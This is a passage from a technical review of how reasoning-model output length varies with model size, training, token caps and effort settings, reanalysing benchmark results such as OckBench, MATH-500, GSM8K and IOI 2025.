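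|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 21.5%, 116,222 tokens | 9.0%, 200,282 | 23.3%, 48,894 | 50.0%, 37,287 |
| 35B-A3B | 46.0%, 43,364 tokens | 45.0%, 72,916 | 41.7%, 13,769 | 55.0%, 13,878 |
| 122B-A10B | 53.5%, 23,554 tokens | 44.0%, 33,166 | 68.3%, 13,874 | 55.0%, 14,045 |
| 397B-A17B | 67.5%, 26,178 tokens | 57.0%, 35,771 | 85.0%, 19,404 | 67.5%, 12,355 |

The smallest model's answers are 4.4 times as long as the largest model's, but length declines unevenly with size. It falls by a factor of 2.7 from the 9B model to 35B-A3B and by a further factor of 1.8 to 122B-A10B, then rises by 11 percent at the largest model. On programming questions, the largest model writes 40 percent more than 122B-A10B, and its accuracy is 17 percentage points higher.

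Much of the difference therefore comes from the 9B model, the only dense one of the four. Active parameter count does not explain its long answers, because the model uses three times as many parameters per token as 35B-A3B. A power law through the smallest and largest models has an exponent of −0.39 in total parameters. Without the 9B model, the exponent is only about −0.21, which is within Laber and colleagues' interval for the index task.

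The comparison between 35B-A3B and 122B-A10B is good evidence that some larger models reason more concisely. On mathematics, the two models are almost equally accurate, at 45 and 44 percent, but the larger one writes less than half as much. On programming and science, they write almost exactly the same amount.

DeepSeek V4 shows a much smaller difference on the same questions. At maximum effort, V4 Pro averaged 72,626 tokens and V4 Flash 83,585, although Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters. Pro used fewer tokens than Flash on mathematics and science but 42 percent more on programming. Pro's accuracy was slightly lower, at 80.0 percent against 82.5 percent for Flash.

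### How much wrong answers can explain

Wrong answers are often longer than correct ones, because a model that finds no solution may keep trying. In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model to decide when to reason and plotted the lengths of its answers. When it reasoned and got the answer wrong, many of its answers were very long, and some reached the context limit. A less accurate model can therefore write longer answers on average, even if its correct answers are as short as those of a more accurate model.

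The average length $\bar L$ splits into two parts,

$$\bar L = a\,L_c + (1-a)\,L_w,$$

where $a$ is accuracy, $L_c$ the average length of correct answers and $L_w$ that of wrong ones. Suppose that wrong answers are twice as long as correct ones, and that the lengths of each kind are the same for the 9B and 397B models. The 9B model would then average $0.215 + 0.785 \times 2 = 1.785$ times $L_c$, and the 397B model $0.675 + 0.325 \times 2 = 1.325$ times $L_c$. The ratio is 1.35, far below the measured 4.4.

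Wrong answers being longer than correct ones can't explain the whole gap. If wrong answers were equally long for both models and correct answers took no tokens, the ratio would be $0.785/0.325$, or about 2.4. The 9B model's correct answers, its wrong answers, or both must therefore be at least 1.8 times as long as the 397B model's.

On mathematics, answer length differs 5.6-fold between the models, but the difference in accuracy can explain at most a 2.1-fold difference. On science, the figures are 3.0 and 1.5. On programming, however, the 9B model gets 23 percent right and the largest gets 85 percent, so accuracy could explain the whole 2.5-fold difference in length if wrong answers were about five times as long as correct ones.

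OckBench's averages could still be consistent with correct answers being the same length at every model size. If both models took 20,000 tokens for a correct answer, the 9B model's wrong answers would have to average about 143,000 tokens and the 397B model's about 39,000. Larger models would then save tokens by failing sooner, or by stopping when they fail, rather than by reasoning more concisely when they succeed. Telling these explanations apart requires separate lengths for correct and wrong answers.

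*When to Think and When to Look* (Bi, Bellos and colleagues, 2025) made that separation for models that read images as well as text. It tested Qwen3-VL models with 4B, 8B and 32B parameters and InternVL3.5 models with 4B and 8B, all of which use Qwen3 language models. Each model answered every question ten times from MMMU, a benchmark of problems with images in 30 academic subjects. In reasoning mode, the models could write up to 32,768 tokens.

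Answers became shorter as model size increased from 4B to 8B to 32B, on easy, medium and hard questions and in both reasoning and direct mode. Moving up one model size often shortened answers by about as many tokens as moving down one difficulty level. Correct reasoning also tended to be shorter at 32B than in smaller models on questions of the same difficulty. This is the most direct evidence here that larger models can reach correct answers in fewer tokens. However, the box plots of answer length show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

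A small model mostly solves easier questions, which need less reasoning, while a large one also solves harder questions. Averaging the length of all correct answers would therefore make the small model look more concise than it is, so it is important to group questions by difficulty. Laber and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their questions of a given size are all about equally hard. On ordinary benchmarks, a fairer comparison would use only questions that both models solve.

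### The two smallest R1-Distill models

Shim and colleagues also tested the 1.5B and 7B R1-Distill models, the two smallest in Laber and colleagues' study, on mathematics benchmarks. They used ordinary random sampling and counted all answers. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model averaged 14,195 tokens per answer and the 7B model averaged 7,266. Their results on MATH-500, which has five difficulty levels, show how much of such a difference accuracy can explain.

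| MATH-500 level | 1.5B model | 7B model | Measured length ratio | Ratio if wrong answers were twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 92.1%, 1,199 tokens | 93.5%, 948 tokens | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 91.8%, 1,724 | 93.3%, 1,306 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 85.7%, 2,530 | 95.6%, 1,815 | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 79.4%, 4,006 | 90.5%, 2,800 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 (hardest) | 71.0%, 6,830 | 84.8%, 4,449 | 1.54 | 1.12 |

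The 1.5B model writes more at every level, including the easiest, where the two models are almost equally accurate. The difference grows with difficulty, from 26 percent at level 1 to 54 percent at level 5. The ratios in the last column, which use the same assumption as before, are much too small to match the measurements.

Laber and colleagues' data show the same pattern for these two models. The 7B model's correct answers are shorter than the 1.5B model's on three of their four tasks, and 2.6 times shorter on the index task. However, the 14B and 70B models write more than the 7B model on all four tasks. Whether larger models appear more concise therefore depends on which sizes are compared.

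Shim and colleagues report the same pattern for Olmo 3 and describe the long answers from small models as overthinking. On GSM-Plus, a set of modified school arithmetic problems, they found that the 7B models used more tokens than the 32B models and were less accurate. This adds little to the evidence because they give no figures for the difference, and the caption of their graph refers to 1.5B and 7B models instead.

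### Repetition, token limits and the choice of questions

A reasoning model can get stuck repeating the same few sentences until it reaches its token limit. Greedy decoding makes this more likely. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model may assign the highest probability to repeating it, and greedy decoding has no random sampling to break the cycle. In its usage instructions for the Qwen3 models, Qwen tells users not to use greedy decoding in reasoning mode because it can cause endless repetition.

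Repetition is a plausible explanation for the 9B model's average of 200,282 tokens on mathematics. If a normal answer takes 36,000 tokens, about the 397B model's average, and an answer stuck in a loop runs to 250,000, then loops in 77 percent of answers would produce the measured average. That share is large, but it is consistent with the model answering only 9 percent of these questions correctly. The average would also depend heavily on the token limit. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, the same loops would give an average of about 85,000, which is 2.4 times the 397B model's average instead of 5.6 times.

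The 9B model's token averages also suggest that some of its runs failed. Du and colleagues count failed runs as wrong answers but leave them out of the token averages. For the three larger models, averaging the three subjects' token counts, weighted by number of questions, gives the published overall average. For the 9B model, the same calculation gives 122,266 tokens, but the published figure is 116,222. About 14 failures in the 100 mathematics runs would explain the difference.

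These signs do not prove that loops caused the difference. Du and colleagues do not report how many answers reached the limit, but their released result files record why each answer ended. Counting the answers that ended at the limit, or repeating the test with Qwen's recommended sampling, would show how much of the 4.4-fold difference remains once loops are accounted for.

Random sampling reduces repetition but does not eliminate it. In an example from Shim and colleagues, the 1.5B R1-Distill model correctly answered 15 to an arithmetic puzzle about Halley's Comet, then kept restating the answer until its response reached 32,206 tokens. Failing to stop seems to be partly a real effect of size, as the *Mellum2 Technical Report* found with Qwen's 4B models, and a user would pay for those tokens. Laber and colleagues' length figures exclude almost all such cases, because unfinished answers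 counted as wrong.

A low token limit can hide differences in answer length. Under the 8,192-token limit that Zeng and colleagues used, the 0.6B, 4B and 8B Qwen3 models averaged 5,890, 6,132 and 6,252 tokens over four mathematics benchmarks, a range of only 6 percent. This test could not show whether the smaller models would have written much longer answers without the limit.

OckBench's choice of questions probably also exaggerates the differences. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. One writes 5,000 tokens for every question, and the other does the same except on 5 questions, where it gets stuck in a loop and writes 100,000. The second model averages about twice as many tokens as the first. If a benchmark keeps only the 10 questions whose token counts vary most, those 5 will be among them, and the ratio rises to more than 10. The real effect depends on which models Du and colleagues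 used to select the questions. Their filter is useful for finding models that waste tokens, but the resulting ratios are poor estimates for everyday questions.

Differences between tokenizers matter much less. Du and colleagues ran the tokenizers of several major models on the same text, and the token counts differed by at most 10 percent.

### Training can change the length at any size

Developers can make a model write much more or much less without changing its size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 13,769 tokens on OckBench's programming questions. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has the same total and active parameter counts but averaged 47,195 tokens, with slightly lower accuracy (40.0 percent against 41.7). This 3.4-fold increase is larger than the difference between the 9B and 397B models on the same questions.

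Training can also shorten reasoning. Du and colleagues trained the 7B R1-Distill model with reinforcement learning that penalised length, more strongly on easier questions. On mathematics questions from OckBench, its answers fell from 41,415 to 23,671 tokens, while accuracy rose from 14.5 to 15.5 percent. Without such a penalty, reinforcement learning can lengthen answers. Shim and colleagues compared Olmo 3 models of the same size and found that those trained with reinforcement learning wrote more than those fine-tuned on examples, and were modestly more accurate. They attribute the extra length to rewards that depend on correctness but do not penalise token use.

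Zeng and colleagues' experiments show that training can change answer length by different factors at different model sizes, so comparisons within a family may not isolate the effect of size. They trained Qwen3 models with two methods for shortening reasoning. Both protect passages that the model wrote with relatively high confidence and discourage the rest once an answer becomes too long. One does this by changing how training keeps the model close to its starting version, and the other by changing the reward.

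| Qwen3 model | Before training | Changed constraint | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 40.7%, 5,890 tokens | 42.3%, 2,023 tokens | 36.3%, 1,806 tokens |
| 4B | 62.4%, 6,132 | 61.0%, 1,886 | 62.3%, 2,026 |
| 8B | 61.9%, 6,252 | 62.7%, 1,476 | 68.3%, 2,313 |

The 8B model wrote 27 percent less than the 0.6B model when trained with the changed constraint, but 28 percent more when trained with the changed reward. At each size, both versions started from the same weights and used the same training questions, so how length changed with size depended on the form of the penalty. With the changed reward, the 8B model's longer answers also had the highest accuracy.

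Shim and colleagues' training method narrowed the gap in answer length between the 1.5B and 7B R1-Distill models. It rewards short correct answers but allows more reasoning on questions that the original model often got wrong. On AIME 2024, it cut the 1.5B model's answers from 14,195 to 10,236 tokens and lengthened the 7B model's from 7,266 to 7,855. The 1.5B model's answers were almost twice as long as the 7B model's before training and 30 percent longer afterward.

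Training may explain Laber and colleagues' result. All five R1-Distill models learned to imitate R1's reasoning, so they should write answers of broadly similar length, and nothing in their training rewarded the larger ones for finding shorter solutions. Laber and colleagues also point out that current training rewards correct answers but does not explicitly reward short ones. Model size might have a clearer effect on length in a family where each model learned a suitable length for itself.

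### A lower limit on reasoning length

Laber and colleagues also suggest that larger models cannot save many tokens because step-by-step solutions need a certain number of operations. Theory supports a version of this idea. Laber and colleagues classify their tasks using the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), a framework by Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues that describes how much information a language model can carry from one part of its input to another.

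When the input is cut into two parts at any point, the model may summarise the first part in a fixed number of bits and look up a fixed number of individual tokens in it. It must then answer using only this information and the second part. A problem is BAPO-easy if the same limits are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

Parity is easy because a single bit can record whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Index is also easy because the model needs to look up only one element. Majority, the problem of deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros, is hard because the summary has to store a count, and larger counts need more bits. Laber and colleagues conjecture that addition and brackets are hard too.

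A model can get around these limits by writing down intermediate results. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues later proved that, for some BAPO-hard problems including majority, the number of chain-of-thought tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$. This is roughly because a language model processes text from left to right, so nothing it writes later can change its summary of the earlier input. Each new token lets the model look up only a few more items. If it can look up $b$ items per token, covering $n$ items takes about $n/b$ tokens.

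This limit applies to a model of any fixed size. A larger model might look up more items at once, which would reduce the minimum number of tokens, but the minimum would still double whenever the input doubled. Larger models therefore still need long reasoning on sufficiently long problems of this kind.

The measured lengths seem to grow more slowly than this. On addition, $\alpha$ was between 0.47 and 0.80, while growth in proportion to $n$ would give 1. These values are compatible with a constant number of tokens per added number if answers also include a large fixed part, such as restating the question and checking the result. For example, if an answer takes $3{,}000 + 20n$ tokens, going from 10 to 500 numbers makes the list 50 times as long but the answer only about four times as long, from 3,200 to 13,000 tokens. Laber and colleagues point out that models can also add several numbers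 at once without writing out each subtotal.

The models probably write far more tokens on these tests than the theoretical minimum. The 70B model took about 9,000 tokens to add 118 numbers correctly, or 77 tokens per number, while writing each number and a running total might take around ten tokens per number. The index task is BAPO-easy, so this argument doesn't imply a minimum that grows with the list, yet the models used between 1,820 and 4,720 tokens to find one element among 118. Large models could therefore become several times more concise on these tasks before reaching the theoretical limit.

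## What reasoning gains as the token budget rises

A model usually writes several times as many tokens in reasoning mode as in direct mode. The extra tokens can raise accuracy a great deal on competition mathematics, but on some other tasks they have no effect or even lower it. The gain also depends on the token limit, because a model whose reasoning is cut off can be less accurate than if it had answered directly.

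### Reasoning on and off

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, weigh the gain in accuracy against the extra tokens with a ratio they call the Token Economy Score (TES):

$$\text{TES} = \frac{\text{accuracy with reasoning} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{tokens with reasoning} \,/\, \text{tokens without}}.$$

Accuracy is in percent, and the token count is the average of all the tokens the model generates per question. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy from 70 to 75 percent while the token count rises from 400 to 2,000. The model gains 5 points using 5 times as many tokens, so the score is 5 divided by 5, or 1.

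Wani and colleagues treat a score of 1 as the break-even point, but they describe this as a convention. One point of accuracy isn't inherently worth one multiple of the tokens. A company that checks drug doses might accept a score of 0.1, while one that sorts customer emails might want 5.

The score also depends on how much the model writes in direct mode. If the direct answers in the example had taken 100 tokens instead of 400, the same reasoning would use 20 times as many tokens as the direct answers and score only 0.25. Negative scores are even harder to interpret, because using more tokens for the same loss in accuracy improves the score. A loss of 5 points scores −1 at 5 times the tokens but −0.1 at 50 times.

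The team gathered 151 results on seven benchmarks, covering 27 model configurations from eight families. Many of the figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Models whose reasoning can be switched on and off give the cleanest comparison, since the reasoning and direct versions of a closed model may differ in other ways. Google's Gemini models had no direct version, so the team compared them with the best direct model from any developer.

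AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, had the highest average score. The averages for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and IFBench, an instruction-following test, were also above 1. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond had much lower averages. Scores varied widely even within one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium effort scored 8.05 on AIME 2025, 3.27 on LiveCodeBench and 1.33 on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 0.34.

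Wani and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. In mathematics and programming, each step depends on earlier results, so writing those results down helps. MMLU-Pro mostly tests recall, which gains less from extra steps.

This explanation is plausible, but the scores also reflect how much room a model has to improve. If a model already gets 85 percent on MMLU-Pro in direct mode, it can gain at most 15 points, so reasoning that takes more than 15 times the tokens cannot reach a score of 1. A model that gets 40 percent on AIME can gain up to 60 points. The averages do not separate this effect from the one proposed above. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, models in direct mode score close to zero. By contrast, a gain of a few points there can look efficient even though the model still fails almost every problem.

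The team left one pair, the direct and reasoning versions of xAI's Grok 4.20, out of its IFBench average because the direct version generated 870,000 tokens and the reasoning version only 48,000. The direct version probably got stuck in a loop, which evidently can happen without reasoning too.

### Facts, palindromes and conversations

Li tested 30 models on obscure facts, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy for 18 of them. The average change across all 30 was +2.3 points, with a range from −11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to +17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li attributes most of the losses to some models declining to answer more often after reasoning, since a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss is therefore weak evidence that reasoning made it worse at remembering facts.

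It may seem odd that reasoning helps at all with facts that nobody can derive. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a paper on how models recall facts, lists three possible mechanisms. (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses an example about the rock band Oasis and the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester.)

- A longer text explores more possible answers, so the right one comes up more often by chance.
- The model may infer the answer from related facts. It might know that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there in the 1990s, and that new bands played early gigs at the club.
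- The model may have stored the answer but be unable to produce it immediately. Writing down details of the band's early history can then bring it up.

The paper argues that the third mechanism matters most. This fits Li's results, in which reasoning helped most with facts of medium obscurity and did not help with the most obscure ones. A model can recall famous facts without reasoning and has probably not stored the most obscure ones. Reasoning helped DeepSeek V4 Pro with more obscure facts too, raising its accuracy in the second most obscure of the seven tiers from 16.5 to 46.4 percent.

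Reasoning can also lower accuracy on simple tasks. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, a string that reads the same forwards and backwards. Half of the strings were palindromes.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Direct mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Reasoning helped when the prompt had no examples and hurt when it had one or four. With four examples, the whole loss came from real palindromes, of which the model recognised 90.75 percent in direct mode and 77.25 percent in reasoning mode. Every answer was readable, so formatting errors do not explain the loss. The examples may have led the model to reason less carefully, because each one shows a question and an answer without any reasoning. Greedy decoding may also have contributed. Larni and colleagues used it throughout,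 although Qwen advises against it for Qwen3's reasoning mode.

Gemma 4 31B performed almost identically with reasoning on and off on four of the six tasks. Larni and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds nothing useful for this model on such tasks. With four examples, its scores in the two modes were the same to one decimal place for counting characters, finding letters and picking the longest string. However, the scores would also match if the model had barely reasoned in those runs, so its token counts matter for interpreting the result.

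*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) used seven benchmarks to test models in conversations with several turns. Reasoning raised Gemma 4 31B's average score from 69.0 to 70.2 percent with 3.7 times the tokens, and Qwen3.6-27B's from 65.3 to 66.3 percent with 5.5 times. These gains correspond to a TES of about 0.3 and 0.2. Qwen's average combines large changes in both directions. Its score rose from 61.3 to 76.1 percent on safety and from 65.4 to 72.5 on personalisation, but fell from 67.2 to 51.5 on Multi-IF, a test of following instructions over several turns. This drop is surprising given the high returns on IFBench, and a token limit may well have caused it.

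### Small budgets on medical questions

Bi and colleagues tested models at seven reasoning budgets, rather than only with reasoning on or off: 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, and no limit. They used Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 235B parameters and DeepSeek-R1 models from 1.5B to 70B. The models answered questions from 15 datasets, each with 200 multiple-choice questions. Fourteen datasets cover seven medical specialties at two levels of difficulty, and the last comes from a kidney disease journal.

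Accuracy rose fastest up to 256 tokens and more slowly beyond 512. Bi and colleagues report total gains of 15 to 20 percent for smaller models and 5 to 10 percent for larger ones. They summarise the results with

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log(T+1) + \beta \log M + \gamma,$$

where $T$ is the reasoning budget in tokens, $M$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $\gamma$ depends on the difficulty of the dataset. They give $\alpha \approx 0.08$ and $\beta \approx 0.12$, with accuracy as a fraction, so 0.08 means 8 percentage points.

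These coefficients are too large for the reported results with either of the usual logarithm bases. The formula does not specify the base.

| Change | Formula, natural logs | Formula, base-10 logs | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget from 0 to 1,024 tokens | +55 points | +24 points | +15 to 20 (small models), +5 to 10 (large), with no limit |
| Size from 1.7B to 235B | +59 points | +26 points | +17.5 on the harder heart-disease questions |

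The paper uses natural logarithms in its graph and in its calculation of the gain per token, but these give the worse match to the reported gains. The mismatch is even larger if those gains are relative changes rather than percentage points. Reproducing the reported gains at 1,024 tokens with natural logarithms would require $\alpha$ to be between 0.02 and 0.03 for small models and around 0.01 for large ones.

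The formula is also inconsistent with the paper's finding that small models gain more. It adds separate terms for budget and size, so moving from no reasoning to a budget of $T$ adds $\alpha \log(T+1)$ whatever the value of $M$. The graph's caption gives small models a steeper slope, about 0.095 instead of 0.08. This contradicts the single value in the formula, and the difference is still too small, since the reported gains of small models are about twice those of large ones.

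A formula that allows for this difference needs a term in which budget and size interact, such as

$$\text{accuracy} = (\alpha - \delta \log M)\log(T+1) + \beta \log M + \gamma.$$

For example, with natural logarithms, $\alpha = 0.0265$ and $\delta = 0.0028$ give gains at 1,024 tokens of about 17 points for a 1.7B model and 8 points for a 235B model. These values of $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are illustrative, chosen to match the reported ranges. The larger models also started from higher scores, so they had less to gain.

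The logarithmic curve summarises average accuracy reasonably well, but individual questions can behave very differently. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with a brain haemorrhage stares at the tip of his nose, and the model has to say which part of the brain is damaged. All six Qwen3 models answered wrongly with 0, 64 and 128 reasoning tokens. Four answered correctly from 256 tokens upward, and the other two from 512. Under the logarithmic formula, by contrast, 60 percent of the gain between 0 and 1,024 tokens comes from the first 64.

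A likely explanation is that each question has a threshold, the number of tokens the model needs to reach the decisive step. If these thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, average accuracy rises with the logarithm of the budget, much as the average over Li's seven tiers rises with the logarithm of model size.

Bi and colleagues recommend 256 to 512 tokens for standard diagnoses, though this range may not apply to other tasks. With no limit, Qwen3-235B usually wrote 1,000 to 2,000 tokens on these questions and sometimes more than 10,000, well above the largest fixed budget.

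### What a hard output cap does

In the medical tests, a model that used up its reasoning budget could still write an answer. Many systems instead set one limit for reasoning and answer tokens combined, so a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no answer.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic problems.

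| Model | Cap, in tokens | Direct mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 512 | 93.2% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,024 | 94.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 512 | 95.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4,096 | 98.0% | 87.5% |

A 512-token cap cut off 99.3 percent of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning answers, so its 18.4 percent accuracy barely reflects how well it reasons. Direct answers fit easily within the cap. Qwen3-8B's averaged about 150 tokens, which is enough for a short worked solution.

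When the token cap interrupted Qwen3-8B, the scoring program could take the last number in the text as the answer. Without this fallback, the model's reasoning scores would have been even lower, dropping from 56.9 percent to below 6 percent at 512 tokens.

Accuracy under a cap of $b$ tokens is an average over finished and unfinished answers:

$$\text{accuracy}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + \bigl(1-F(b)\bigr)\,\alpha_t,$$

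where $F(b)$ is the share of answers that finish within the cap, $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of those answers, and $\alpha_t$ is the accuracy of the ones that the cap cuts off. (The $\alpha$ in the medical formula is unrelated.) For Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens, 37.4 percent of answers finished and 99.0 percent of these were right, while 31.8 percent of the others were right. The total is $0.374 \times 0.990 + 0.626 \times 0.318 = 0.569$, which matches the measured score. The 99.0 percent does not mean that reasoning almost always succeeds when it has enough room, because the answers that finish early are mostly to easy questions.

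Setting this expression equal to the accuracy of direct mode, $d$, gives the share of answers that must finish before reasoning catches up:

$$F = \frac{d - \alpha_t}{\alpha_c - \alpha_t}.$$

With Qwen3-8B's figures at 512 tokens, $F$ is $(0.931 - 0.318)/(0.990 - 0.318)$, or roughly 91 percent, an approximation because $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_t$ change with the cap. A cap slightly above the average length is therefore not enough for reasoning to catch up with direct mode. Qwen3-8B's reasoning caught up at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where its answers averaged only 744 tokens.

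Reasoning needs a higher token cap on harder questions. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 54.8 percent on MATH-500 in reasoning mode and 68.4 percent in direct mode. With 4,096 tokens, reasoning was slightly ahead, at 71.0 percent against 68.6. Direct mode is therefore far more accurate only under a tight cap, which a comparison at 2,048 tokens alone would not show.

Nie and colleagues also claim that the loss from a cap grows with model size, because larger models write longer chains. But they mainly compare Qwen3-8B with two models from the newer Qwen3.5 family. Within each family, size makes little difference. At 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.5 percent and Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4 percent. On a smaller sample of 120 problems, Qwen3-32B scored 60.0 percent, close to the 8B model's 56.9 percent on the full set. The results fit a simpler explanation, that Qwen3.5 models write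 longer chains than Qwen3 models on these problems.

A token cap may also explain Qwen3.6-27B's poor result on Multi-IF. *UniDial-EvalKit* allowed 4,096 tokens per reply in reasoning mode, and Qwen's outputs averaged about 2,000 tokens across the seven benchmarks, so some replies probably hit the limit. Each conversation receives the score of its worst reply, so one cut-off reply can lower the score of the whole conversation. A typical Multi-IF conversation has three replies. If the cap cut off one reply in 12 at random, and those replies scored zero, about 23 percent of conversations would score zero. This would lower the average from 67 to about 52 percent, almost exactly the measured drop.

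The paper instead attributes the drop to a conflict between reasoning and control over the output. It does not report how many replies reached the cap, which would help settle the question. Its main ranking gives further reason to suspect the cap, which was only 1,024 tokens per reply there on most benchmarks. Four models in reasoning mode (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) scored between 26 and 34 percent on Multi-IF, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 75 and 65 percent in direct mode. Qwen3-Max is an exception, with 69 percent in reasoning mode.

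Interrupted reasoning can still improve accuracy if the model answers in a separate step. Nie and colleagues first ran Qwen3-8B on each MATH-500 problem in direct mode with up to 512 tokens. If that attempt did not finish, the model reasoned for up to 2,048 tokens. If the reasoning did not finish either, the model used its partial reasoning to answer in direct mode. This procedure scored 67.2 percent, compared with 55.0 percent without the last step. In an earlier trial on 106 hard problems, where the limit interrupted every chain of reasoning, the extra step raised accuracy from 10.4 to 35.8 percent.

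Several short attempts can also be a better use of a limited number of tokens than one long one. When Qwen3-8B wrote five direct answers to each problem, each capped at 1,024 tokens, it used 2,685 tokens per problem, and the most common answer was right 76.6 percent of the time. A single reasoning answer capped at 4,096 tokens used nearly as many, 2,567, and was right 71.0 percent of the time.

### Where returns flatten

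Effort settings impose no hard cap on tokens, so they better show what happens when the model has enough room. Wani and colleagues report the change in accuracy at each step up in effort, and that change divided by the growth in tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the approximate growth in tokens, which we can use to estimate the accuracy gain for each doubling of tokens.

| Model and change in effort | Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Tokens multiplied by | Points per doubling of tokens |
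|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high to xhigh | GPQA Diamond | +0.3 | 1.7 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.5, high to xhigh | Humanity's Last Exam | +1.3 | 1.7 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | MMLU-Pro | +1.5 | 5.9 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | AIME 2025 | +2.3 | 2.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | LiveCodeBench | −0.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | GPQA Diamond | −1.7 | 2.7 | −1.2 |
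| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Humanity's Last Exam | +2.4 | 1.6 | +3.7 |

The gains from a larger token budget are small at best, but they persist on the hardest questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both gained about 2 to 4 points each time the budget doubled. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing and V4 Pro lost accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.2 used nearly six times as many tokens to gain 1.5 points.

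The accuracy losses of V4 Pro and GPT-5.2 are too small to be good evidence of overthinking, the cause that Wani and colleagues suggest. A model can overthink by introducing false alternatives or drifting from the instructions after it reaches a good answer. But GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so V4 Pro's loss of 1.7 points is only three or four questions. It is safer to conclude that maximum effort brought no measurable benefit there.

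The TES falls at every step in the table, even where accuracy improves. GPT-5.2's TES on AIME 2025, for example, dropped from 8.05 to 3.76. Much of this decline comes from how the score is calculated. Once reasoning has brought a large gain, doubling the tokens lowers the score unless the gain also doubles, which is impossible for a model already near 100 percent accuracy. The accuracy gained from the additional tokens is a better guide to whether the higher effort is worthwhile.

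Some tasks benefit from much larger budgets. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) reports tests of four models on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. The team split the competition's six problems into 39 subtasks. The models wrote up to 5,000 programs for each subtask, and the best one counted. The limit was 64,000 tokens per program for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 120,000 for Qwen3-235B-A22B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

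Qwen3-235B stopped improving at a limit of about 48,000 tokens, while the two gpt-oss models and DeepSeek-R1 kept improving up to their own limits. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 were ahead of the gpt-oss models at short limits, but the gpt-oss models overtook them at long ones. The ranking of these models therefore depends on the token budget.

The plateau may occur because Qwen3-235B seldom writes more than 48,000 tokens, so raising the limit changes nothing. Longer reasoning could still help it. Samadi and colleagues note that the gpt-oss models write longer reasoning on difficult problems. For gpt-oss-120b, the reported total of 7.3 billion tokens averages about 37,000 per program.

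Counting the best of 5,000 attempts also hides some kinds of progress. If a model solves a subtask in 0.1 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is already 99.3 percent. Raising the success rate tenfold would make a single run ten times as likely to succeed, but would barely change this score. The plateau does show that longer limits did not enable Qwen to solve more subtasks.

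Writing more programs also raised the score. Under the competition's limit of 50 submissions per problem, gpt-oss-120b scored 332 out of 600 with 50 programs per subtask and 447, enough for a gold medal, with 5,000. The gain averaged about 17 points for each doubling of the number of programs. Choosing which programs to submit took another 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing them.

Longer reasoning did not reliably indicate a better program. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277 points, less than the 300 from choosing at random. Length was more useful within groups of programs that had produced identical outputs on test inputs. When the program with the longest reasoning represented each group in the selection process, the score was 447 points, compared with 406 for a random representative. A higher token limit helps with problems that need long solutions, but the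 longest attempts at a given problem also include many in which the model is not making progress.

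## A small reasoning model or a larger model that answers directly

The computation used for a reasoning model's extra tokens could instead go toward running a larger model that answers directly. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2025) compared the two options in a controlled experiment. A reasoning model usually does better than a direct model of the same size. When both use the same amount of computation, the larger direct model is usually the better choice, though the results for open-ended questions are less clear from about 7B parameters up.

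### Two sets of students from one teacher

The teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered every prompt twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The researchers then trained each student, a Qwen2.5 base model in one of five sizes from 0.5B to 14B, on one of the two sets of answers. Both sets came from the same teacher and prompts, so a difference between two students of equal size comes from the reasoning. The researchers also tuned the learning rate for each size and each kind of student.

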